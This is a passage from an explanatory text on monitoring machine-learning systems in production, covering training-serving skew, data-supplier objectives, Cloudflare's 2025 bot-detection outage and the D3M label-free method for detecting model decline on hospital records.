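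The remaining check looks for training-serving skew, where the same feature is computed differently in training and in live use. This often happens because the two use separate code, since training code has to be easy to change and live code has to be fast. When a team adds a new feature, it also has to reconstruct the feature's past values from stored data, usually with another program.

To find skew, engineers log a sample of live cases with the feature values the model received, and give each case an identifier. When the same cases appear in the training data, software compares the two sets of values, which should be identical, and reports how many features differ and in how many cases. If a mismatch affects a fraction $f$ of cases, the chance that a sample of $n$ cases contains no affected cases is $(1-f)^n$. For a mismatch that affects one case in a thousand, that chance is 5% with a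 sample of 3,000.

Comparing only summaries, such as the average, the highest value and the share of missing values, takes less computation but can miss serious errors. If a faulty join gives every customer the account age of the next customer in the list, these summaries stay the same, although nearly every row is wrong. Comparing the values case by case reveals the error, provided only one of the two programs contains the faulty join.

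### When seconds become milliseconds

For example, an online shop might use a model to estimate the chance that an order is fraudulent. One feature, supplied by another team, is the number of seconds the customer spent on the site before paying. If that team starts sending milliseconds instead, an average visit of 240 seconds arrives as 240,000.

Suppose the model is a logistic regression with a weight of −0.002 per second, because thieves tend to hurry, and the rest of the score for a typical order adds up to −3. Before the change, the model gives that order a fraud probability of

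$$\sigma(-3-0.002\times240)=\sigma(-3.48)\approx3.0\%.$$

After the change, the score is $-3-480=-483$ and the probability is practically zero. The probability is also practically zero for an order placed after a visit of 30 seconds, so the shop approves nearly everything. A lower limit on the number of orders held for review would help, but an upper limit would not. Prediction bias would reveal the fault only eventually because, according to the Stanford lecture notes, customers typically have one to three months to dispute a charge.

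The table shows which data checks would catch the fault on the first day. The last column covers a harder case, in which milliseconds come only from a new version of the shop's phone app that accounts for 1% of orders.

| Check | All orders in milliseconds | 1% of orders in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Type is a whole number | No alarm | No alarm |
| Under 1% of values missing | No alarm | No alarm |
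| Freshness and number of rows | No alarm | No alarm |
| At most 2% of values above 7,200 (two hours) | Alarm | No alarm |
| Median close to last week's | Alarm | No alarm |
| Average close to last week's | Alarm (1,000 times higher) | Alarm (11 times higher) |
| Live values match training values | Depends on the route | Depends on the route |

The range check catches the full change because any visit longer than 7.2 seconds now exceeds the limit. It misses the partial change because the engineers allowed for a few odd values. The average catches both, since even a few enormous values raise it a lot:

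$$0.99\times240+0.01\times240{,}000\approx2{,}638.$$

For the same reason, one customer who leaves a page open for a month can set off a false alarm, though not in a check on the median. Checking each version of the app separately would let the range check and the median check catch the partial change as well.

The case-by-case comparison detects differences between training values and live values, so it can miss a supplier's fault that affects both equally. If the shop trains on logged live values, both sides are in milliseconds and match. The fault shows up as a mismatch on every affected order if the shop instead rebuilds the feature from an archive that still uses seconds.

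Retraining the model soon after the change would not solve the problem, because the training data would contain both units. A value of 5,000 could mean 83 minutes or five seconds. Once all the training data are in milliseconds, the model can learn a weight a thousand times smaller and work as before. Until then, the shop should convert the new values back to seconds.

A change by a factor of 1,000 is easy to detect. But if a supplier switched prices from dollars to euros, the values might change by less than they normally do from week to week, and neither the range nor the average would reliably show it. Breck and colleagues warn that a change at the source can alter a feature's meaning without producing values strange enough to trigger an alarm. They advise teams to read their suppliers' announcements and make sure each supplier knows who uses its data. Suppliers can also help by publishing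 changed values under a new name. If the other team had done this, the old feature would have gone missing and set off an alarm.

An alarm can also reflect a real change in demand. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood describes a fictional yarn shop where customers complain of "weird" search results and revenue is falling. Its engineers compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier, and find that a warm spring has made people want lighter yarn. The main supplier of light yarn has run out, so the model recommends other things. Both the data and the model are fine, but statistical tests for drift, which compare whole distributions, would still raise an alarm. According to the Stanford lecture notes, however, bugs inside a company cause a large share of what looks like a change in the outside world.

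### Working out what a supplier has to deliver

In Resilience in Action, Underwood advises setting an objective for a supplier by starting from what the model is for and asking what would happen if there were no objective. For a fraud model, a company can estimate how much money it loses for each hour the model is behind.

Suppose a new kind of fraud costs the shop $3,000 an hour until the model learns to recognise it, and the owners are willing to lose $12,000 each time. They have four hours after the first recognisable cases to put a new model into use. If training takes two hours, and checking and installing the model takes another 30 minutes, the supplier has 90 minutes to deliver the data. A reasonable service level objective would be that the data is no more than 90 minutes old 99.9% of the time.

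The objective also has to allow for how slowly a pipeline catches up after an outage. Underwood says that an eight-hour outage might take anywhere from 16 to 200 hours to make up. The reason is that new data keep arriving while the pipeline works through the old. If it can process $k$ hours of data in an hour, it reduces the backlog by only $k-1$ hours in that time, so after an outage of $h$ hours it needs

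$$\frac{h}{k-1}$$

hours to catch up. Underwood's range corresponds to pipelines that can work 50% faster than data arrive ($k=1.5$) and only 4% faster ($k=1.04$).

At the shop, even the faster pipeline would miss its objective. The data would be more than 90 minutes old for the last 6.5 hours of the eight-hour outage, and for the 13 hours the pipeline then needs to bring the delay from eight hours down to 90 minutes. That is 19.5 hours in total, and the objective allows about 43 minutes a month. A supplier that accepts such an objective therefore needs spare capacity as well as a way to prevent most outages. Adding computers does not always help, because some kinds of training become unstable if they run too fast.

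A daily average would be a poor measure of the delay. Underwood points out that fraudsters try things constantly and will discover if a company falls behind between 2 and 4 p.m. every day. They can then save their new schemes for those hours, so the company has to meet its objective even at the busiest time of day.

Besides arriving late, data can miss an objective by being incomplete, too small, too big or differently distributed on some slice (Underwood, 2021, *SRE for ML*). For example, an oversized file of features set off a large outage at the internet company Cloudflare in 2025. The shop's objective might therefore also require the number of orders from each country to stay within 30% of the same hour a week earlier, with exceptions for holidays and sales. McGlohon adds that the people who own the data should know where and when others need them, and that everyone should know whom to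 contact when something goes wrong.

### Getting an alert to the right models

Sculley and colleagues recommend that the control plane act on a supplier's alert. To do so, it must first identify which data are affected, for what period, and which models use them. At the shop, an alert might report that visit lengths have been wrong since 9 a.m. The control plane could then keep orders placed after 9 a.m. out of the training data and stop the live model from using visit lengths.

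Dropping a feature safely takes some preparation. If the software replaced the visit length with zero, the model would treat every customer as having rushed, and its fraud probability for the typical order would rise from 3.0% to 4.7%. Filling in the usual 240 seconds leaves that order's score unchanged, but the model can no longer distinguish hurried customers from patient ones. Blocking the training data also prevents the model from learning about new kinds of fraud until the data are repaired.

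By 2013, Google could look up which models used which data. McMahan and colleagues describe an index that covered thousands of input signals and hundreds of active models. A signal is a source of features, such as the words in an ad or the user's country. Each model-training system recorded in the index which signals it used. People and software added notes to each signal, for example that it was due to be withdrawn or that it worked only on some platforms.

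When a team withdrew a signal, engineers could find every model that used it and track the work of replacing it. When a team improved a signal, the index let them notify the signal's users so they could try the new version. Automatic alerts checked the signals used by new and existing models, and software marked unused signals for deletion. McMahan and colleagues say this saved many engineering hours, but give no measurements.

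An index can also help engineers find the cause of a fault. Underwood says that if a model has trained well every day for two years and suddenly gets much worse, the infrastructure is a likely cause, and if five models from five teams get worse at the same time, it is almost certainly the cause. Engineers can then use the index to find which signals the five models share and check those first. This works only for models whose inputs are recorded, so a team that copies another team's data into a spreadsheet without reporting it will not appear in the index or get the alert.

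### When a supplier fixes a mistake

Like the spam filter that had learned to discount a reputation score, the shop's model can become less accurate when a supplier corrects an error. Suppose the team supplying visit lengths had always counted every second twice by mistake. The shop's model would have learned a weight of −0.001 per recorded second, equivalent to −0.002 per real second, and its predictions would have been fine. When the supplier fixes the bug, all the recorded lengths fall by half.

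For the typical visit of 240 seconds, the feature's contribution to the score changes from −0.48 to −0.24, and the predicted chance of fraud rises from 3.0% to 3.8%. For a visit of 20 minutes, the contribution changes from −2.4 to −1.2, and the predicted chance more than triples, from 0.45% to 1.5%. The correction therefore does the most damage to predictions for customers who make long visits, whom the model had correctly rated least likely to commit fraud.

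The corrected values are all within the shop's range limits, so only a comparison with earlier averages would raise an alarm. An engineer who investigated the alarm would find that the new data were right.

It is safer for the supplier to publish the corrected feature as a new version and keep the old one running. The shop can then recompute past visit lengths, train a model on the corrected values, compare it with the old model, and switch the feature and the model together. Google's index supported this by recording versions and notifying users of improvements. If the shop switched only the feature or only the model, the model in use would receive values computed differently from those it was trained on. For the same reason, if the shop later rolls back to the old model, it also needs to return to the old version of the feature.

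### How much of this is automatic

Teams still do much of this work by hand. In the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), engineers described taking turns on call, writing rules by hand to catch bad results, and working in teams to keep their pipelines going. The researchers had expected engineers to have automated most of the work of running models.

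The faults have not changed much either. An article from the IEEE Computer Society on failures in AI systems ranks data problems among the most frequent and hardest to detect. Its examples are schema changes that silently break features, features that arrive late, and supplier outages that leave inputs incomplete. The schema, freshness and volume checks are meant to catch these faults. The article also lists failures of the control plane, such as sending requests to the wrong version of a model, so a company that lets its control plane respond to suppliers' alerts has to test those responses too. Practitioners writing in ACM Queue find it "sobering how little we actually understand" about running and monitoring models well.

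In *SRE for ML*, Underwood says it is unsettled whether a model's builders or the engineers who run the infrastructure should handle a drop in its quality. The builders know what the model is supposed to do, but once a model is stable, the cause is often a stalled pipeline or a lack of computing capacity. At Google, according to Underwood's interview, a team of 12 or 13 reliability engineers looked after systems that ran thousands of models for hundreds of other teams. These engineers could not know what each model was for or how fresh its data had to be, so a model's owners have to work out how fresh the data must be and put that in writing for their suppliers.

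## Cloudflare: when a supplier of data changed without warning

On 18 November 2025, engineers at Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, and websites around the world then showed error pages for about three hours. The database supplied a list of features to a model that distinguishes people from bots. Later that day, Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, published a detailed account of how the fault spread from the database to the websites.

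Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors. They deliver stored copies of pages, block attacks and pass other requests on to the site. They handled more than 55 million requests a second in 2024, according to Means's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*.

### A new feature file every five minutes

Many of those requests come from bots, which are programs that copy content, try out stolen passwords or buy up scarce goods. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, a model estimates the probability that a person sent a request and converts that probability to a score from 1 to 99. A score below 30 means the request probably came from a bot. Website owners can write rules such as "block every request that scores below 30".

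The model runs inside the core proxy, the program that handles each request passing through Cloudflare's network. The proxy reads a feature file that lists the features the model uses. Bot operators change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to all its servers. To save time, the proxy reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. In November 2025, the model used about 60.

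A query to ClickHouse, database software that spreads large tables over many computers, produces the list. Cloudflare's "default" database holds the tables that users normally query, and its "r0" database holds the pieces that make up those tables. The query asked for the name and type of every column in a table of request features, and each column became one feature. The query did not specify a database, but that had never mattered because the account running it could see only the columns listed under "default".

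At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit access to "r0" as well. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that they wanted to apply limits to individual users, so that one person's bad query could not disrupt everyone else's. The query that built the feature file now returned columns from both databases, which filled the file with duplicates. The proxy crashed when the file passed 200 features.

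The database change was correct, and the query, as written, returned accurate results. The fault was an old assumption about what those results would contain. One commenter on Hacker News thought the bigger mistake was building such an important list from a database's description of its own tables instead of keeping a separate official list of features.

### Why doubling 60 does not make 200

Doubling about 60 features gives about 120, well below the limit of 200. To exceed that limit, the list had to grow to more than 3.3 times its original size. Prince writes in one place that the file doubled in size and in another that the change "more than" doubled the rows, but does not explain how about 60 features became more than 200. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet networks, repeats both numbers without explaining the increase either.

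The file may already have listed more features than the model used. If it had 101 rows, doubling them would give 202. Alternatively, "r0" may have contributed more than one copy of each column. Prince's account gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

If the file had really grown to only 120 features, the proxy would have accepted it, because the limit was meant to control memory use, not to detect bad data. The model might then have received repeated inputs without anyone noticing. A check for duplicate names would have rejected the file at either size. So would a comparison with the previous file, since the size had been fixed until then.

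### Three minutes to detect, three hours to repair

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes after first errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions | −23 |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors | 0 |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem | 3 |
| 13:05 | Staff move two affected services to an older proxy | 97 |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger | 129 |
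| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation and spread of new files | 176 |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most services recover | 182 |
| 17:06 | All services work normally | 338 |

(Prince also gives 11:20 as the start. Cloudflare later described the outage as lasting about two hours and ten minutes, which fits neither starting time.)

Most of the delay came from finding the cause. An automated test detected the problem quickly, but staff took more than two more hours to find that a data file was responsible. They then needed 47 minutes to stop the bad files and test an old one, and six minutes to install a good file everywhere.

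The errors came and went, which made them hard to interpret. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only if it ran on a part they had already updated. If a fraction $u$ of the cluster has the update and each query runs on a random part, a file is bad with probability $u$. The chance that a file differs from the one before it, good after bad or bad after good, is

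$$2u(1-u).$$

Halfway through the update, each new file would have a 50% chance of being bad. With 12 files an hour, the network would switch between working and failing about six times an hour. At 90%, it would switch about twice an hour. Once the update was complete, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

Prince notes that internal errors rarely clear up on their own like this. Staff suspected an attack, partly because there had recently been a series of very large ones. Then Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its network, also went down. An attacker seemed a natural explanation, but the timing turned out to be a coincidence.

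When a Hacker News user called gucci-on-fleek asked why the repair had taken so long, Prince gave three reasons: staff had suspected an attack, they had no way to insert a good file into the queue that fed the servers, and they had to restart processes on a large number of machines. Errors appeared first in London, where it was working hours, and staff mistook them for an attack arriving through WARP, a Cloudflare service that carries users' internet traffic. They temporarily switched off WARP in London, which made the outage worse for its users there.

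The five-minute pattern was a clue to the real cause. If each error report had included the version of the feature file in use, engineers could have grouped the errors by version and seen that some files always failed and others never did.

An earlier fault in the same bot-detection system was much easier to trace. Means describes an update that made the system flag legitimate visitors as bots. Cloudflare was releasing the update to one group of data centres at a time, and its monitoring showed accuracy falling in each group as the update arrived. Engineers reversed it before it reached most of the network. In November, the feature file went everywhere at once, so they had no servers still on the old version to compare with the rest.

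### An error page or a score of zero

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the bad file made both versions fail. The new proxy returned error pages. The old one kept running but could not compute bot scores, so it gave every request a score of zero.

In Cloudflare's documentation, a score of zero means "not computed". Because zero is less than 30, a rule that blocks scores below 30 would have blocked everyone, while a rule that blocks scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone in. Prince reports that customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives, meaning real people treated as bots. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

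According to Cloudflare, only large customers who pay for the full Bot Management product can write rules on individual scores. The company recommends that product for online shops and banks, so many of the people blocked were probably trying to buy something or reach their accounts.

The failure that produced error pages was far easier to detect, because Cloudflare constantly counts the standard codes those pages carry, and the count is normally very low. On the old proxy, the count did not rise. A shop's own records might even have looked reassuring, because they would have shown a sudden wave of bots and a rule that blocked all of them.

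The loud failure probably did more harm that day, because it affected sites whether or not they had blocking rules, but Prince does not say how many customers each failure affected. At 13:05, while still looking for the cause, staff moved two of Cloudflare's own services to an older version of the proxy. Prince says this reduced the disruption, even though the older version had the same fault.

A silent failure can still do more harm in total if it lasts longer. If a loud failure blocks all visitors for three hours, and a silent one blocks only the quarter who visit sites that use the score to block bots, the silent failure does as much damage after 12 hours. In November, repairing the file ended both failures. If every customer had still been on the old proxy, Cloudflare might have had to wait for shops to complain, and the shops would first have had to realise that the blocked "bots" were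 shoppers.

The default score also matters. If the old proxy had given every request a score of 99, all visitors would have reached the sites, but so would all the bots. That failure could have lasted the longest, because no visitor would have complained about being let in.

### What the scores would have shown

A check on the distribution of scores would have exposed the silent failure almost at once, without anyone needing to know which requests really came from bots. Suppose 2% of requests normally score zero because another feature handles them before the model can. On the old proxy, the share would have jumped to 100%. Even if the old proxy carried only a tenth of all traffic and the rest was normal, the share across the network would have risen to

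$$0.1\times100\%+0.9\times2\%=11.8\%,$$

enough to set off an alarm at 5%. Measuring the share separately for each version of the proxy would have shown where the fault was.

The average score would also have fallen, but it is a weaker signal because a real wave of bots lowers it too. Such a wave produces scores of 1 or more, not zeros.

Cloudflare had the data for such a check. Means describes a system that collects the distribution of bot scores and compares the scores with traffic whose origin the company already knows, broken down by properties such as the browser. That comparison could mislead in a case like this one, because a score of zero looks correct for a known bot. Accuracy on known bots would appear perfect, and the problem would show only in the set of known people. If the software left out zeros because they mean "not computed", both sets would shrink, and engineers would have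 to count the scored requests to notice.

When Means wrote, the team was still planning automatic alerts for drops in the model's performance. Prince's timeline for November does not mention an alarm about scores. The investigation began with errors in a data storage service that depended on the proxy, several steps away from the model.

### A limit that crashed the proxy

The limit of 200 features existed to stop the bot-detection module from using too much memory. Lorin Hochstein's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) describes the failure as an example of "saturation", in which a complex system reaches one of its limits. Every system has such limits, so engineers have to decide in advance what happens when it reaches one.

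Cloudflare's new proxy was written in Rust, a programming language in which a function that might fail returns either a value or an error. The programmer can write instructions for handling the error or use "unwrap", which takes the value if there is one and otherwise halts that part of the program. The code that loaded the feature file correctly detected that the file was too large, but because it used "unwrap", the error crashed the proxy, which every visitor depended on.

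Stopping at a limit would have been right for Knight Capital, because a router that sends no orders loses no more money. But when Cloudflare's proxy stops, the websites behind it go down too. The proxy had at least three alternatives to stopping. It could have read only the first 200 features, but the query sorted them by name, so it might have lost the ones that came last alphabetically. It could also have passed requests on without a score, or kept the previous file, which had worked five minutes earlier.

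Keeping the old file looks like the best choice here. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing similar outages, reaches much the same conclusion. According to the plan, if the system had used sensible defaults in place of the corrupted file, the worst result would have been the loss of the latest fine-tuning for the bot-detection models. Engineers could also have contained the fault at a second point, by having the proxy let traffic through with a passable classification even after the bot-detection module had failed.

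Both remedies replace an obvious failure with one that is easy to miss. If the proxy keeps using an old file and nobody notices, the model gradually gets worse at detecting bots as they change. The proxy therefore also has to report when it rejects a file, and someone has to monitor the age of the file in use.

### Checking your own files like a stranger's

Prince promised that Cloudflare would check configuration files from its own systems as strictly as it checks input from users. A colleague's mistake can do as much damage as an attack, because a faulty file affects the proxy in the same way whatever the cause. Programmers expect users to send oversized, malformed or malicious data, but a file from a colleague's database seems safer. A schema check of the kind Google's pipelines use could have required at most 200 features, no duplicates, and only feature names the model already used.

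Cloudflare also promised to add more switches for turning features off across the whole network, review how each part of the proxy handles errors, and stop error reports from overwhelming its computers. During the outage, debugging software had used so much processing power that even successful requests were slow.

The plan that followed in December added gradual release for configuration changes. Cloudflare already released new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and reversed it automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes had skipped these steps and reached most servers within seconds.

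One Hacker News commenter pointed out that this file failed as soon as the proxy tried to load it, so a trial load on one machine would have been enough to catch the fault. Others accepted that Cloudflare had no choice but to skip gradual release, which seems to conflict with the need to respond quickly to new bots. But even a trial on live traffic can be short. Sending the file to 1% of servers for one minute exposes about as many requests as 0.6 seconds of a full outage. A minute is long enough to catch a crash, although measuring a slight loss of accuracy would take longer.

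### The kill switch of 5 December

Cloudflare had not finished these repairs when its network failed again on 5 December. Its engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They needed the proxy to inspect larger requests and released that change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they decided to turn it off.

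They did this with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The switch used the system that sends configuration changes to every server within seconds. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The old proxy skipped the rule as intended, but later tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and returned an error.

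The failure lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, much as in November. This time they identified the cause soon after making the change, and reversing the change ended the outage. The new proxy handled the skipped rule correctly, but the old version, unlike in November, failed with visible errors.

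The bug had existed for years, but nobody had tried the combination of kill switch and rule that triggered it. Cloudflare had promised more kill switches as part of its November repairs. Hochstein, in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), is "a huge fan" of kill switches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and therefore new ways to fail.

Hochstein also cautions against concluding from two outages so close together that Cloudflare had become less reliable. If 12 independent accidents fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is

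$$\frac{12!}{12^{12}}\approx0.005\%,$$

so clusters are normal. This is a good argument about timing, but the two outages also had a cause in common. In both, a change reached the whole network before anyone had seen its effect on a small part of it, and Cloudflare itself identified this as the main problem to fix.

### What the repairs changed

The repair programme then caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers were replacing a risky manual job with an automatic one. The new program was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Its request for the list left a value blank, and the system returned every customer's blocks instead of only those awaiting removal. As in November, a query with a missing condition returned too much data, and the program that received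 the data did not check it.

The program withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that average pace, an action limit of 50 blocks would have stopped it in a little over two minutes. Cloudflare has since promised automatic controls that halt changes made too fast or too broadly.

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. Most configuration changes now spread gradually and are reversed automatically if monitoring finds a problem. If the proxy cannot read a new bot-detection file, it keeps the old one, and if the old one is missing, it lets traffic through. Programmers may no longer use "unwrap" in live code, and services must check that their suppliers' data are in the expected state before using them. AI models review all code for violations of these rules.

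Cloudflare believes that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible for the crash, since error pages are easy to count. Whether the system would also catch the silent failure early depends on what each team chooses to measure. On the old proxy, a gradual release monitored only for errors would have sent the bad file through every stage, because that proxy gave every visitor a score of zero without returning any errors.

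## A hospital experiment: detecting decline before outcomes are known

Cloudflare could have detected its silent failure from the bot scores alone, because they all became zero. A model that slowly gets worse usually produces scores that look ordinary, so engineers find the decline by comparing its predictions with outcomes. In 2025 a team based mainly in Toronto used the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to test a method that detects decline without outcomes.

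### Labels that come late, never or altered

Computing prediction bias requires labels. The model in the hospital experiment predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so the hospital has to wait 14 days to label a patient who survives. In fraud detection and credit scoring, the wait is weeks to months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

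Some labels never arrive. If a bank rejects a loan application, it will not find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

As with sepsis alerts, acting on a prediction can change the outcome that is later used as the label. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% chance of dying under normal care. Doctors respond by watching them more closely, and only 20 die. The measured bias is then +10 percentage points, although the model was right about the risk under normal care. Retraining on these outcomes would lower the predicted risk for similar patients, and doctors might then watch them less closely.

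### Why tests on inputs raise so many false alarms

The common substitute is a statistical test of whether live inputs differ from a reference sample, such as last year's patients. For the average of one feature, with $n$ cases in each sample, the test statistic is

$$z = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. A value above about 2 normally counts as a real difference.

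Suppose patients' ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, and the average patient is now about two months older, so $d$ is 0.01. The statistic is about 7 with a million patients in each sample, which sets off the alarm, but only about 0.2 with a thousand, which does not. The effect on the model is equally small in both cases. Real populations always differ a little, so a test with enough data will nearly always raise an alarm.

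By contrast, a test on small samples can miss a large shift. With 20 patients in each sample, a nine-year increase in average age gives a test statistic of only 1.6. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) similarly reports that two widely used monitoring packages generally detected a shift in satellite images more often as the number of images per test increased.

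Testing many features causes many false alarms. The hospital data have about 900 features per patient, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 45 alarms each time the tests ran, even if nothing had changed.

Engineers can base the alarm on the size of a change instead. Leest and colleagues give the example of alerting if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. This prevents alarms about trivial differences, but a large change can still be harmless. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, its patients become much younger on average, but the model may easily predict that nearly all the new patients will survive.

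Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues agree in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025) that drift detection is a poor measure of harm. They estimate the model's performance directly from unlabelled cases, assuming that only the mix of inputs has changed.

### How D3M works

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposed Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree about patients like those in the training data and disagree about unfamiliar patients, about whom the deployed model is also more likely to be wrong. D3M raises an alarm when this disagreement becomes unusually high.

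1. Engineers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of possible scores for each patient instead of a single score. Averaging over the range gives the main prediction, which is the one doctors would use.
2. They draw a random batch of old patients whom they did not use for training. The batches in the hospital experiment had 200 patients. This step needs no labels.
3. For each patient in the batch, software picks one of the possible scores at random, converts it to probabilities, and draws an outcome from them. It then calculates the share of patients whose drawn outcome differs from the main prediction. It does this 5,000 times and keeps the highest share.
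4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 batches, which shows how high the maximum disagreement normally gets.
5. Once the model is in use, the software calculates the maximum disagreement for each batch of new patients. At a significance level of 10%, it raises an alarm if the result is at least as high as the 90th percentile of the 1,000 earlier values.

Suppose the model is 90% confident about each of 200 patients. A typical draw differs from the main prediction for 20 of them, and the most extreme of 5,000 draws differs for about 37. The alarm threshold would be about 40. If the model's confidence fell to 85%, the most extreme draw would differ for about 50 patients and set off the alarm.

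This example works because, at the setting used for the hospital data, the chance that a drawn outcome differs from the main prediction is one minus the model's confidence. D3M as implemented therefore mostly tests whether the model has become less confident on average. If a model is wrong about new patients but just as confident as before, D3M will probably miss the errors.

D3M takes little compute to run and doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which matters for hospitals that may not keep or share patient records. Detectron, the closest alternative, has to train new models on the original training data each time it checks a batch.

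### What the guarantees assume

The mathematical guarantees apply to an ideal version of D3M. This version considers every model $h$ that is accurate enough on the old data and finds the one that disagrees most with the main model. If $d_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $d_{\text{new}}(h)$ are the shares of old and new patients on which $h$ disagrees with the main model, the ideal version detects whether

$$\max_h d_{\text{new}}(h) > \max_h d_{\text{old}}(h).$$

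With enough data, it detects such a rise with high probability. When no accurate model disagrees more on new patients than on old ones, its false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level.

The proofs assume that there are two possible outcomes, that the inputs fully determine the outcome, and that the rule connecting them has not changed. Hospital data do not meet the second assumption, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

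Even under these assumptions, the ideal version can miss a decline. Suppose one plausible model disagrees with the main model on 2% of old patients and 9% of new ones, while another disagrees on 12% of old patients and 5% of new ones. The first model's disagreement has risen by seven percentage points, but the maximum disagreement has fallen from 12% to 9%, so there is no alarm. A more accurate main model would help, because fewer plausible models would then disagree with it on old patients, but more data would not.

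More disagreement does not prove that the model has got worse, either, since the main model may be right and the others wrong. An earlier version of the paper gives a condition under which rising disagreement implies a decline, but the condition cannot hold when the inputs have shifted. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs, but the share of cases on which two models disagree can change by at most that distance.

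The practical version also departs from the theory. Nguyen and colleagues found that its random draws often correspond to models that would be inaccurate on the old data. The case for D3M therefore depends mostly on its experimental results.

### Detection rates on three benchmarks

The team tested D3M on three public datasets where models were known to do worse on the new data, so an alarm on that data was always correct. They trained one model to diagnose heart disease using data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then gave it data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. They trained another to recognise objects in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then gave it CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected in a similar way. They trained the third to detect cancer in tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset, then gave it images from a different hospital in the same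 dataset.

The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 50 cases.

| Method | What it measures | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | Changes in the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Deep ensemble | Uncertainty of several networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
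| Classifier test | Whether a classifier can tell old cases from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Deep kernel MMD | Difference between inputs, by a learned measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| H-divergence | Difference between statistical models of the inputs | 37% | 4% | 23% |
| Detectron | Disagreement, with new training for each batch | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Disagreement, without new training | 69% | 74% | 99% |

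Detectron and D3M were the most consistent. Several of the others hardly ever detected the change in the new photographs, which look much like the old ones even though models make more mistakes on them. D3M's detection rates on the three datasets were 38%, 40% and 89% with 10 cases, and at least 99% with 200.

D3M's results also varied a lot between training runs. The 69% for heart disease is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 33 points, so a hospital that trained the system once could get a much worse monitor.

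The false alarm rate was below 10% because Nguyen and colleagues measured it on old data for each run, discarded runs above 10%, and continued until they had ten that passed. A hospital could do the same. But the team also chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the declines in the experiment. A hospital can't do that for a decline that hasn't happened yet, so it should expect lower detection rates.

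A false alarm rate just under 10% is high for routine use. A hospital that checked one batch a day would get up to about 36 false alarms a year. If one batch in 50 came from a period of real decline and D3M detected 74% of those, only about one alarm in eight would be genuine. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help, since a real decline usually lasts and two false alarms in a row should be rare.

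### Seven hospitals and a pandemic

The hospital records came from GEMINI, a Canadian research programme on general hospital medicine. The features included laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission. The team measured performance by the area under the curve, the same measure used for the sepsis model.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so any alarm would have been false. D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods.

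In the other experiment, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups in which the share of patients over 85 ranged from 0% to 100%. Performance fell clearly as that share rose, and every method detected the decline. The paper shows the alarm rates only in charts, and it gives the significance level as 10% in the text but 5% in the chart captions.

The results over time are the more valuable evidence, because the changes happened naturally and D3M mostly raised no false alarms. But the model's performance did not decline in those years, so the experiment cannot show whether D3M would detect a natural decline. The age experiment was artificial, and it was fairly easy because about 0.8% of the younger patients died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of those over 85. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that D3M may be ready for practical use, which seems premature.

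The hospital would also gain little time on this task. It knows within 14 days whether each prediction was right, so an early alarm saves about two weeks, plus the time needed to collect enough deaths for a reliable comparison. An early alarm would be much more useful for loans that take a year to go bad.

### A larger test in 2026

Nguyen and Rahul Krishnan, who both worked on D3M, returned to the problem with new colleagues in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 existing label-free methods, not including D3M, on 14 datasets. The models were prior-fitted networks, which learn from millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. The shift was harmful in seven datasets, where it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and the team counted the other seven as harmless.

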